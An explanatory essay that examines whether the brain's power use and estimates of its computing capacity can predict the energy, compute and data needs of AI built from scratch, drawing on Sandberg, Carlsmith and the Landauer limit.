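# Does the human brain predict the resource needs of AI built from scratch?

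## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The human brain runs on roughly 10 to 20 watts. People estimating how much electricity, hardware and training advanced artificial intelligence will need have often started from the brain, because it is at least a working example. Forecasters call a biological quantity used this way a biological anchor. Critics doubt that we can learn much from these anchors about *de novo* AI, meaning AI that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. Today's large language models are de novo AI, even though they learn from text that people wrote.

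A short exchange between a physicist and a brain-emulation researcher contains most of what is at issue.

### Krauss's sum and Sandberg's reply

In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) explained why he did not share most worries about thinking machines. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. The brain uses about 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10^12, or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Krauss assumed that computer efficiency doubles every three years. Since 2^40 is about 10^12, closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

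*TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy use, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, and one of Krauss's artificial minds would need more than 200 times as much.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, replied in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016). Among other objections, he disputed Krauss's three-year doubling time. He cited *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011), which found that computations per kilowatt-hour, measured at full load, had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Using that rate reduces Krauss's estimate from 120 years to about 63.

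On this point, though, Krauss was more accurate than the correction. He was writing about the past decade, and Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, which revisits the 2011 data, finds that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to 2.6 years. At that rate, 40 doublings would take 104 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a doubling time of two years for the specialised chips that run AI, which would reduce the total to 80 years.

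None of these dates is very reliable, because each assumes that the trend continues for 40 doublings. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled how far present transistor technology can go and estimated a 50% chance that progress will stop before a further 200-fold gain, which is fewer than eight doublings. Krauss himself thought 40 doublings extremely unlikely unless computers changed the way they compute, and he expected thinking machines to need a very different architecture. Strictly, then, his calculation applies to the computers of 2015, and Sandberg's first objection was that few AI developers feel limited to those.

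### Where the 10 terawatts come from

Krauss did not show how he reached 10 terawatts, and the whole calculation depends on that figure. Sandberg tried to work backwards from it, and following his attempt requires knowing a few units.

A watt is one joule of energy per second. Engineers count a computer's work in floating-point operations, or FLOP: one FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres driven. FLOP/s, the number of such steps per second, is a rate, like speed. The power a machine draws follows from its rate of work:

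power in watts = operations per second × joules per operation

Sandberg assumed 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation as the average for the world's computers. Dividing 10 terawatts by that gives 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's rate.

The figure of 25 nanojoules looks like a mistake. In a 2015 blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg estimated that the world's computers performed about 10^20 operations per second and used one petawatt-hour of electricity a year, out of more than 22 petawatt-hours produced. That comes to about 1 nanojoule per operation. The later paper seems to have counted all the world's electricity as used by computers.

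Correcting the slip weakens Krauss's argument further. At 1 nanojoule per operation, his machine performs about 10^22 operations per second. A brain that did the same on 10 watts would use 10^-21 joules per operation. But erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules (the Landauer limit), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, more than the brain would be using. The limit does not apply to operations that erase nothing, so this is not conclusive. Still, the brain probably does not perform 10^22 operations per second of the kind a computer performs, and a good part of the factor of 10^12 probably comes from assuming that a machine would have to.

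The rest of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of computer. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at its peak, according to Ho and his co-authors. If one operation counts as one FLOP, H100s would need about 7 gigawatts to supply 10^22 FLOP/s. That is still a very large amount of power for one mind, but it is less than a thousandth of 10 terawatts, and only eight years had passed since Krauss wrote, not thirty.

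Sandberg's main objection, which does not depend on this arithmetic, is that it is a mistake to assume a person and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task, since the machine may work on a more compact representation of the problem. Unless the human way of thinking is the best one or the easiest to build, he concluded, we should expect de novo AI to use "different, potentially very compressed and fast, processes". A compressed process reaches the same result with fewer operations. People who repeat that line tend to leave out his next point, that the brain's resource needs prove only that a system of that efficiency can exist, and that "far less or far more efficient systems" might do the same mental work.

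### Task, procedure and hardware

The phrase "the same mental work" doesn't distinguish between a task, the procedure used to do it, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The rest of the argument depends on this distinction. In adding up a grocery bill, for example, the task is to find the total, and arithmetic determines the correct total regardless of the order in which the items are added. One procedure is to add the last digits first and carry when the sum passes nine. The hardware can be the wires and transistors of a cash register, or a shop assistant with a pencil.

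The cash register is a common example in teaching the ideas of the vision scientist David Marr, and the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* uses it too. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) made a slightly finer division, into four levels that he called "nearly independent". In his account, the problem determines what has to be computed, while the available hardware shapes the mechanisms that compute it.

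The energy a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses. The procedure sets the number of operations, and the hardware mostly sets the energy per operation. Adding the grocery bill's £3.40 and £2.75 column by column takes three small additions and a carry, while counting out 615 pennies gives the same answer in about two hundred times as many steps. If a machine needs a hundred times fewer operations than a brain, but its hardware uses a thousand times more energy on each, it uses ten times as much energy overall.

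### Different does not mean cheaper

Sandberg's conclusion suggests three claims that people often conflate: that AI need not copy human cognition, that it probably will not, and that it will therefore need fewer resources.

The claim that AI need not copy human cognition is about what is possible. One machine that gets a human result by other means, such as a cash register doing addition, is enough to establish it for that task.

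The claim that AI probably will not copy the human way is a forecast about which procedures engineers and training runs will find. Sandberg's "unless" matters here because the human way may happen to be the easiest to reach, for example if a system learns from large amounts of human writing. Trained AI could then drift towards it without anyone intending that. Only examining the inside of trained systems can settle the matter.

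A task can be done in many ways unlike the brain's, and we can't tell from the difference alone whether the one developers find will need more operations than the brain or fewer. Counting pennies, for example, is different from adding in columns and takes far more steps. To conclude that AI will need fewer operations, we must also assume that the brain is wasteful at the tasks in question and that developers will find a leaner method.

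Sandberg offers some support for that premise. Biology can only build with living cells, organisms have to assemble themselves from the inside, and evolution solved the problems of a particular environment. But he also notes that energy tightly constrains biology, and that the brain has too little of it to fire more than about 1% of its neurons at once. An organ under that pressure has probably shed a lot of waste already. A company with money and a grid connection is under much less pressure to do so. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, treats it as an open question how brain-like hardware must be to match the brain's mix of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. If it must be very brain-like, silicon could need more resources than the brain for a long time, however much its procedures improve.

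The human brain is an existence proof that human-level thinking can run on about 20 watts, so the minimum power it requires is no higher than that. This doesn't limit how much power the machines we build will use, or show how far below 20 watts a better design could go.

Some researchers deny that a machine could match the brain with less computation. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) compare a car with an ox. The two are built differently, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work. Likewise, they argue, a machine need not reproduce the brain's biology, but "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They rule out clever shortcuts in code, and they do not count success at a limited task, such as solving mazes or producing text, as evidence against their view.

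The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physics fixes the work needed to move the cart, while a bill can be totaled in different numbers of steps. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that totaling a bill is a limited task and that general intelligence is different. That may be true, but they assume it without arguing for it.

Their numbers also measure something else, the power needed to imitate neurons. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail, where simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts and ran some 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaling up to a human brain and correcting for the slowness, they find computers 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient than brains. At that ratio, simulating one 12-watt brain would take over 300 terawatts, thirty times Krauss's figure. They allow that a model without the precise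 biological detail might reduce this by a factor of 1,000, but that model would still imitate neurons.

### De novo AI and brain emulation

The research programme of imitating neurons is called whole brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Deciding how much detail is enough means choosing a level of description, which can range from molecules through neurons to whole thoughts.

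*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at the chosen level of description. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

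Brain figures bear more directly on emulation than on de novo AI. An emulation copies the brain's procedure as well as its task, so its resource needs depend directly on the number of neurons and synapses. De novo AI shares only the task. Sandberg saw two reasons to emulate a brain: nobody can work out another way to build AI, or somebody wants a copy of an existing brain for its own sake. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* describes an intermediate route, which copies most of the brain's functionality without necessarily understanding it. How far brain figures apply to such a system would depend on how much it copied.

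The routes also face different obstacles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that progress or stagnation in deep learning may not carry over to emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. They add that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of mammal brains are now memory and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power. A brain's FLOP/s would therefore be an incomplete guide to the resources needed even for emulation.

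### Four resources

So far "cheaper" has mostly meant energy, but a forecaster may be asking about any of four things, and the answers need not agree.

| Resource | What it covers | Usual unit | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Operations a finished model spends on its answers (also called inference compute) | FLOP per token, or FLOP/s | The brain's activity during a task |
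| Training compute | All operations spent on producing the model | FLOP | The brain's activity while a person grows up |
| Data | The material the model learns from | Tokens | What a child sees, hears and reads |
| Energy | Electricity for training or for running | Joules or watt-hours; watts for the rate | The brain's 10 to 20 watts |

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Data efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience.

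One of Sandberg's own examples shows that the answer can differ between learning time and data efficiency. He points to a system that learned to solve analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes, years faster than human children. But a child would have to get through more than 400,000 snippets a day to cover the same material in ten years, so the child is far more data-efficient.

A machine's power draw alone does not show how much energy it uses for a task. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* compares the brain's 20 watts with the world's largest supercomputer, which draws over a million times more, but the two do different jobs. A data centre answering a million people at once could draw a million times a brain's power and still use no more power per person than a brain would.

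## What figures for the brain's computing power measure

Researchers can measure how many watts a brain uses, but not its rate of computation, because they have not agreed on what counts as one operation in a brain. An engineer can count the additions and multiplications a chip performs, but in a brain, voltages spread through branching cells and chemicals cross the gaps between them. To estimate the brain's computing power, researchers must first choose which of these events to count, and published figures differ mostly because of that choice.

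A spike, or action potential, is a brief pulse of voltage that travels along a neuron's output fibre, the axon. A synapse is a junction where an arriving spike releases chemicals that change the voltage of the next neuron. The human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and close to 10^15 synapses.

### Counting signals

One approach works backwards from the energy supply. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated how many signals a brain can afford to send. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a small bare gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. Merkle took one such jump as the basic operation. The cell membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, and the cell has to recharge it after each jump. The energy this takes is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage. With 9 × 10^-13 farads and 0.11 volts,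 that comes to about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Merkle put the brain's total power at 25 watts, rounded it down to 10 because not all of it goes on useful computation, and divided:

10 watts ÷ (5 × 10^-15 joules per jump) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

A jump only moves a signal along, so Merkle converted jumps into synaptic operations, which are closer to computing. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse takes about a millisecond, so in that time the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes about one synapse per millimetre, or one synaptic operation per jump. The conversion is rough because it applies a guess about the path of visual signals to the whole brain.

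Merkle compared the result with two other estimates. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second gives 10^16 synaptic operations a second. Scaling up from the retina, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had done in his forecasts, gives only 10^12 to 10^14, but those operations are additions, and Merkle thought an addition represented more computation than a synaptic event. He settled on 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. This thousandfold range reflects both ignorance about the brain and differences in what the estimates count.

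The physicist Karlheinz Meier also started from energy, in a calculation that Sandberg reports. If 10^11 neurons each fire about once a second and each spike uses 10^-10 joules, the spikes use 10 watts. If 10^15 synapses each receive about one signal a second and each signal uses 10^-14 joules, the synapses use another 10 watts. Together these equal the brain's 20 watts. The energies per spike and per signal also match a count of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. A spike takes about 10^9 ATP molecules and a synaptic transmission about 10^5, and each molecule supplies about 10^-19 joules.

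The match is less impressive given how the brain uses its energy. Sandberg also cites Peter Lennie's 2003 study, which attributes about 13% of the brain's energy use to spikes, about 1% to releasing and recycling transmitter chemicals and moving calcium, and 38% to keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage. If Lennie is right, Meier's calculation assigns the whole 20 watts to events that use only a fraction of it.

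Merkle and Meier both estimate that the brain has around 10^15 synaptic events per second. To convert this figure to FLOP per second, we still need to know how many FLOP a computer must perform to reproduce one synaptic event.

### How much detail to keep

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend on the level of detail at which neurons are described. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron describes the currents of ions through the cell's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich devised a much simpler model that leaves out the ion currents and is meant only to reproduce the neuron's spiking. According to figures from Izhikevich that Sandberg cites, simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes about 1,200 FLOP with the Hodgkin-Huxley model and 13 FLOP with Izhikevich's.

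If we assume, as Sandberg does, 10^11 neurons with about 8,000 synapses each, simple multiplication gives the cost of a whole brain:

| Model | FLOP/s for each unit | Number of units | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, one unit per neuron | 13,000 | 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one unit per neuron | 1.2 million | 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one unit per synapse | 1.2 million | 8 × 10^14 | about 10^21 |

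The computing power needed to copy the same brain rises by a factor of more than 700,000 across the rows because the copies become more detailed. The figures therefore measure the detail of the copy rather than the brain's capability.

The range widens further when models include molecules. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. These correspond roughly to networks of spiking neurons, detailed electrical models of each cell, and models that also track the cell's chemistry. Including coarser and finer levels widens the range to about 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

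Researchers cannot determine which level is right by adding computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open empirical question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Some experts would include only neurons and their connections, while others suspect that hormones, supporting cells or the shapes of individual molecules matter too. Sandberg mentions people at the other extreme, who think conscious thought is what really matters, and it may handle 40 bits a second or less. He concluded that you can get "any answer you want" by picking a number of operations for the brain and then working out the energy required.

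### Carlsmith's four methods

For AI built from scratch, it is more useful to know how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not the machine copies the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) addresses that question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

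Carlsmith's mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to preserve its performance on tasks. The table above uses a crude version of this method. He found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thought the reasons to go lower were stronger than the reasons to go higher.

The functional method takes the computing power an artificial system needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Sandberg used this kind of reasoning against very high figures. Graphics chips could already transcribe speech tolerably well in 2015, and if the brain needed 10^22 FLOP/s, such a chip would have only about 10^-11 of the brain's computing power. Speech recognition uses a small part of the brain, but surely a larger fraction than that. Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one. Nobody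 is sure of everything the visual cortex does, and the retina, which scientists understand better, may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

The communication method is based on how much information moves around the brain, on the theory that moving data can limit a computer as much as arithmetic does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Sandberg gives its result as around 10^14 TEPS for a human brain. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and had not vetted its estimates.

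Finally, the limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of erasing information to set an upper bound.

Putting these together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. At the H100 chip's peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 700 watts, like a small electric heater, and 10^21 would draw about 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

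If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a better method might need only 10^12, and Carlsmith says that none of his estimation methods directly gives the minimum. He also doesn't claim that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP each second, or anything resembling FLOP. He estimated how much computing power would be enough, and left open how hard it would be to find software that could run within that limit.

Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs, which a real computer may not have. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and may have favoured low figures. His estimate of 10^15 is a judgement based on careful study of the evidence,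 and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### What the Landauer limit allows

The limit method needs only the temperature and the power of the brain. With k at 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin and the body at about 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 works out as follows:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21 joules) = about 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

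Sandberg gives the limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, and so arrives at 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, more than twice the correct number. The formula gives his energy figure if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used instead of the natural one, so he probably made a slip on a calculator. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) give about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, which agrees with the calculation here.

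After the correction, 20 watts allows about 8 million bit erasures per second for each of the brain's 8 × 10^14 synapses. A Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of one synapse takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, which leaves about seven erasures per FLOP. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the total discards 32 bits. So even an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic at body temperature could not run this simulation for every synapse on 20 watts. Sandberg took his version of this calculation as a sign that synapses are quite efficient, but it could equally mean that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations involve far more arithmetic than a synapse's function requires.

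The argument for a cap on FLOP/s requires the further inference that if the brain erases at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second, a computer should not need more than about that many FLOP/s to do the same tasks. Carlsmith put this to David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, whose replies appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020).

Wolpert accepted the division as a rough cap on the number of bits the brain could be erasing, but he thought a rigorous cap on FLOP/s would take a large research project. Landauer derived his formula for a simple case, a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is in contact with surroundings at one temperature. Physicists now use a more general version, in which the minimum energy depends on how much a computation reduces entropy (roughly, the uncertainty about the system's state). A brain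 constantly receives new input and runs many computations at once, so its overall entropy hardly changes. Landauer's original formula also ignores the correlations between distant bits.

One erasure in the brain also need not match one FLOP in a computer. Wolpert pointed out that biochemistry directly carries out some operations that might be hard to simulate in silicon, so a faithful emulation could need more FLOPs than the cap. But he expected the energy budget to greatly overstate the computation needed just to do the brain's tasks, because a neuron uses elaborate machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

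Michael Frank, a physicist who works on reversible computing, was similarly cautious. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020), he told Carlsmith that FLOP/s might not be the right unit and that counting elementary logic operations might be better. He also thought some processes in the brain could be close to reversible, which would let them compute with little unavoidable loss of energy. Wolpert doubted that reversible operations avoid the limit, because reusing the machine requires erasing the records it has built up.

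In another Open Philanthropy interview, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared the Landauer cap to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election. The limit is correct, but the true number is probably far below it. He still found the cap useful against people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes. Wolpert thought anyone who believes that matching the brain takes far more than 10^22 FLOP/s should have a response to the cap. The cap therefore counts against the highest figures in the emulation range, at least as estimates of what thinking requires.

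### How close the brain comes to the limit

People have also used the Landauer limit to judge how efficient the brain is, and their answers differ enormously. Levy and colleagues describe the gap between a neuron's energy use and the limit as the one "disturbing, contradictory observation" against the view that evolution has optimised the brain's energy use.

Sandberg puts the gap at eleven orders of magnitude. He drew on Monteforte and Wolf's analysis of a simple mathematical model of a neural network, which found that the network loses about one bit of information per neuron with each spike. At one spike per neuron per second, a brain loses 10^11 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate would take only 3 × 10^-10 watts at the correct Landauer figure, and the brain uses 20 watts. Correcting the slip therefore still leaves a gap of close to eleven orders of magnitude.

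Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a writer on the risks of AI, estimated in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the limit for its temperature. He based this on the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He was therefore counting the passage of a signal along one stretch of fibre, whereas Sandberg had counted a whole spike.

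Jacob Cannell, who writes on brains and AI hardware, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the limit and that the brain is close to what a physical computer can achieve. According to critics and supporters in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he models a wire or an axon as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long and holding its own bit. In this model, passing a signal down the row means copying the bit from tile to tile, and each copy uses energy.

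The apparent efficiency of Merkle's one-millimetre jump depends heavily on what counts as an operation. The jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. If it counts as moving one bit, that is 1.7 million times the Landauer limit, which is within a factor of four of Yudkowsky's figure. But a millimetre contains a million of Cannell's tiles. If each tile counts as an operation, the same jump uses 5 × 10^-21 joules per operation, less than twice the limit.

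The two sides also treat synapses differently. Cannell models a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents numbers by amounts of electric charge and needs many charged particles to keep random fluctuations from obscuring the result. He estimated that a multiplication with 8 bits of precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules, and Meier's synaptic event uses only ten times that. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, points out that physics does not require analog multiplication. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires erasing only 16 bits, for which the minimum energy is at most 0.32 electronvolts. By that standard, Meier's synaptic event uses about 200,000 times the minimum.

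The same reply disputes how much energy wiring must use. Erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, but moving one does not. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and one could in principle recover the energy used to set it moving. Cannell answered that he meant ordinary computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat, and that alternatives such as superconducting or reversible machines may never be practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

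Entries in a contest for the best technical arguments about Cannell's claims challenged his wiring argument even for ordinary wires. One winning entry worked through the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable, where 94 milliwatts come out for every 1 watt that goes in at 5 gigahertz. The cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses around 0.06 femtojoules (6 × 10^-17 joules) per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed lower bound of about 10 femtojoules. Steven Byrnes, another winner, argued that the tile picture fails because the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire never holds a row of separate bits to copy. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, was much more sceptical of them after the contest, though he called himself a layman and still thought that many of Cannell's points about design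 trade-offs were sensible.

Merkle's figure for an axon is about 5 femtojoules per millimetre, so if a spike carries one bit, the cable uses less than one-eightieth as much energy. But the cable is far too thick to use inside a brain or a chip, and the comparison assumes it performs at its theoretical best. The same contest entry gives a figure of 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for typical wires inside processors, which is more than the axon uses. Cannell therefore has a reasonable case that today's engineers would struggle to beat the brain at moving signals over short distances, but he has not shown that doing so is physically impossible.

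Most of the physicists Carlsmith consulted on this point would agree with Yudkowsky's general conclusion, if not with his number. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to the Landauer limit. He noted that some biological systems move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert had found that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, operate within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, and he expected neurons to be much less efficient. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study by Laughlin and colleagues that fits this view, in which a blowfly's visual system used about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, some 17 million times the limit.

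Counting more bits can produce almost any ratio. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain at 79% of the best possible efficiency. It treats each new segment of a neuron's voltage waveform as erasing the information in the previous one, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, compared with the estimated 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication. That minimum corresponds to about 8 × 10^20 bits per second, eight billion times Sandberg's count. Street (2020), in *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential*, calculated that a single spike could process up to 3.4 × 10^11 bits. That figure is an upper limit set by the Landauer principle, so it would be circular to use it as the actual number of bits in a spike and then conclude that the brain is efficient.

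### Efficient steps and the number of steps

Even if everyone agreed on how much energy the brain uses per operation, we still wouldn't know how many operations a task needs. If Cannell is right, each synaptic event uses about as little energy as it can in a working machine. But someone who takes ten seconds to add two five-digit numbers in their head gets through about 10^16 synaptic events, at Meier's rate. Most of them have nothing to do with the sum, but the brain can't switch those off. A computer needs only one addition, so the brain is an inefficient way to add numbers even if each synaptic event is efficient.

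Sandberg's eleven orders of magnitude don't support the opposite conclusion either, that AI could run on a hundred-billionth of the brain's power. Wolpert estimates that present-day silicon is itself seven or eight orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. An AI running on it could also need more operations than the brain does, which would raise its energy use further.

Yudkowsky uses the physical waste as evidence about the brain's procedures. Neurons are much older than human intelligence, so if evolution has left them half a million times above the limit, it has probably not perfected the newer "software" that runs on them. This is a reasonable guess about how thorough evolution is, but we can't learn from the ion pumps how many steps good reasoning takes. Cannell argues separately that the brain's procedures are efficient too, citing the success of artificial neural networks and his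 record of predicting it. He calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative".

Sandberg calculated that a machine that mimics the brain's small-scale activity should use more than about 10^-10 watts, which he called a very weak bound. The bound applies only to machines that mimic this activity, and one that works on a more compact representation might have far fewer bits to erase.

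## Why a machine might need fewer operations for the same result

The energy figures are consistent with a machine doing the brain's work in far fewer operations, but they are not evidence that engineers can build one. People offer other reasons to expect it. A computer can represent some problems very compactly. People take in and produce surprisingly little information. Electronic steps follow one another much faster than neural ones, and computers can do some calculations exactly that brains can at best approximate. Several of these are better reasons to expect a machine to be fast than to expect it to use fewer operations.

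### Sorting a thousand numbers

Sandberg's example of a compact representation is a list of a thousand items that someone wants in order. A computer sorts it in microseconds, and he reckons that a person needs about an hour. In that hour a 20-watt brain uses:

20 watts × 3,600 seconds = 72,000 joules

A good sorting program makes about n × log2(n) comparisons for n items, which for a thousand items is about 10,000. At the 25 nanojoules per operation that Sandberg assumed, they use:

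10,000 × 25 × 10^-9 joules = 0.00025 joules

The brain uses nearly 300 million times as much energy. At the corrected figure of 1 nanojoule per operation, the ratio would be about 7 billion. A real program must also fetch and move the items, which might multiply its work by ten, but that makes little difference to a ratio of this size.

The computer uses less energy than the brain because it needs 360 trillion times fewer operations, not because its hardware is more efficient. At Meier's rate of 10^15 synaptic events a second, the brain performs 3.6 × 10^18 of them in the hour, at an average of 2 × 10^-14 joules each. The computer uses 25 nanojoules per operation, more than a million times as much.

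The person could take an hour even with a good method. Suppose the items are cards with three-digit numbers. One can deal them into ten piles by the last digit, gather them up in order, and do the same for the middle digit and then the first. That takes 3,000 placements, fewer than the computer's comparisons, at a little over a second each. Each placement uses many operations because seeing a card, reading a digit and moving a hand occupy a whole brain for a second. Sandberg thinks one could connect neurons to sort a list quickly, but people can't use their neurons that way at will, since deliberate thought happens at a higher and more general level.

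Part of the gap also comes from their different starting points. Somebody has already put the computer's numbers into its memory in binary. A machine that had to read handwritten cards through a camera and move them with a mechanical arm would need far more operations and energy, so the person would seem much less wasteful by comparison.

It is unclear how far the sorting example generalises. Sorting has an exactly defined right answer, and programmers know a short procedure that always finds it. We have neither for judging whether a friend is upset or choosing which experiment to run next. A compact representation leaves out whatever doesn't affect the result. When sorting numbers, a program can ignore everything except their order. When judging a friend's mood, the tone of voice might matter, or something that happened last week, and working out which is a large part of the task. Sandberg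 says that the resource needs of AI may turn out to depend only on higher-level representations rather than on billions of neural firings, and that until we understand intelligence "we cannot say".

Being de novo AI does not by itself give a system the compact representation. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest chip for machine learning, estimates that a leading language model used between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP per token. If such a model sorted the thousand numbers by writing them out in order, using at least one token for each, it would need at least 10^14 FLOP, ten billion times the number of comparisons in an ordinary sort. The model could instead write and run a short sorting program, but so could a person with a laptop. In both cases the saving comes from the program, which the model or person must first write using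 their usual, more computation-heavy thinking.

### Ten bits a second

A different argument starts from how little people do with all their neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. Scientific American reported that *Neuron* published the work in January 2025.

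A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure behaviour in bits, one lists the actions a person might take in the next second, gives each a probability p, and adds up −p × log2(p) over the list. The total, called entropy, is high when the person might do many different things and low when the next action is easy to guess. Actions count as different only if the difference matters to the task, so when someone is typing, pressing the same key a little harder is not a different action, but pressing another key is.

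A fast typist manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason, because typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which are harder to predict. Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so learning which one it is means taking in about 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The rates in their full table range from about 5 bits a second for memorising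 binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a typical order of magnitude.

One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. A person's behaviour conveys roughly one hundred-millionth of that. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about 2 bits per spike, transmits about as much information as the person's behaviour does.

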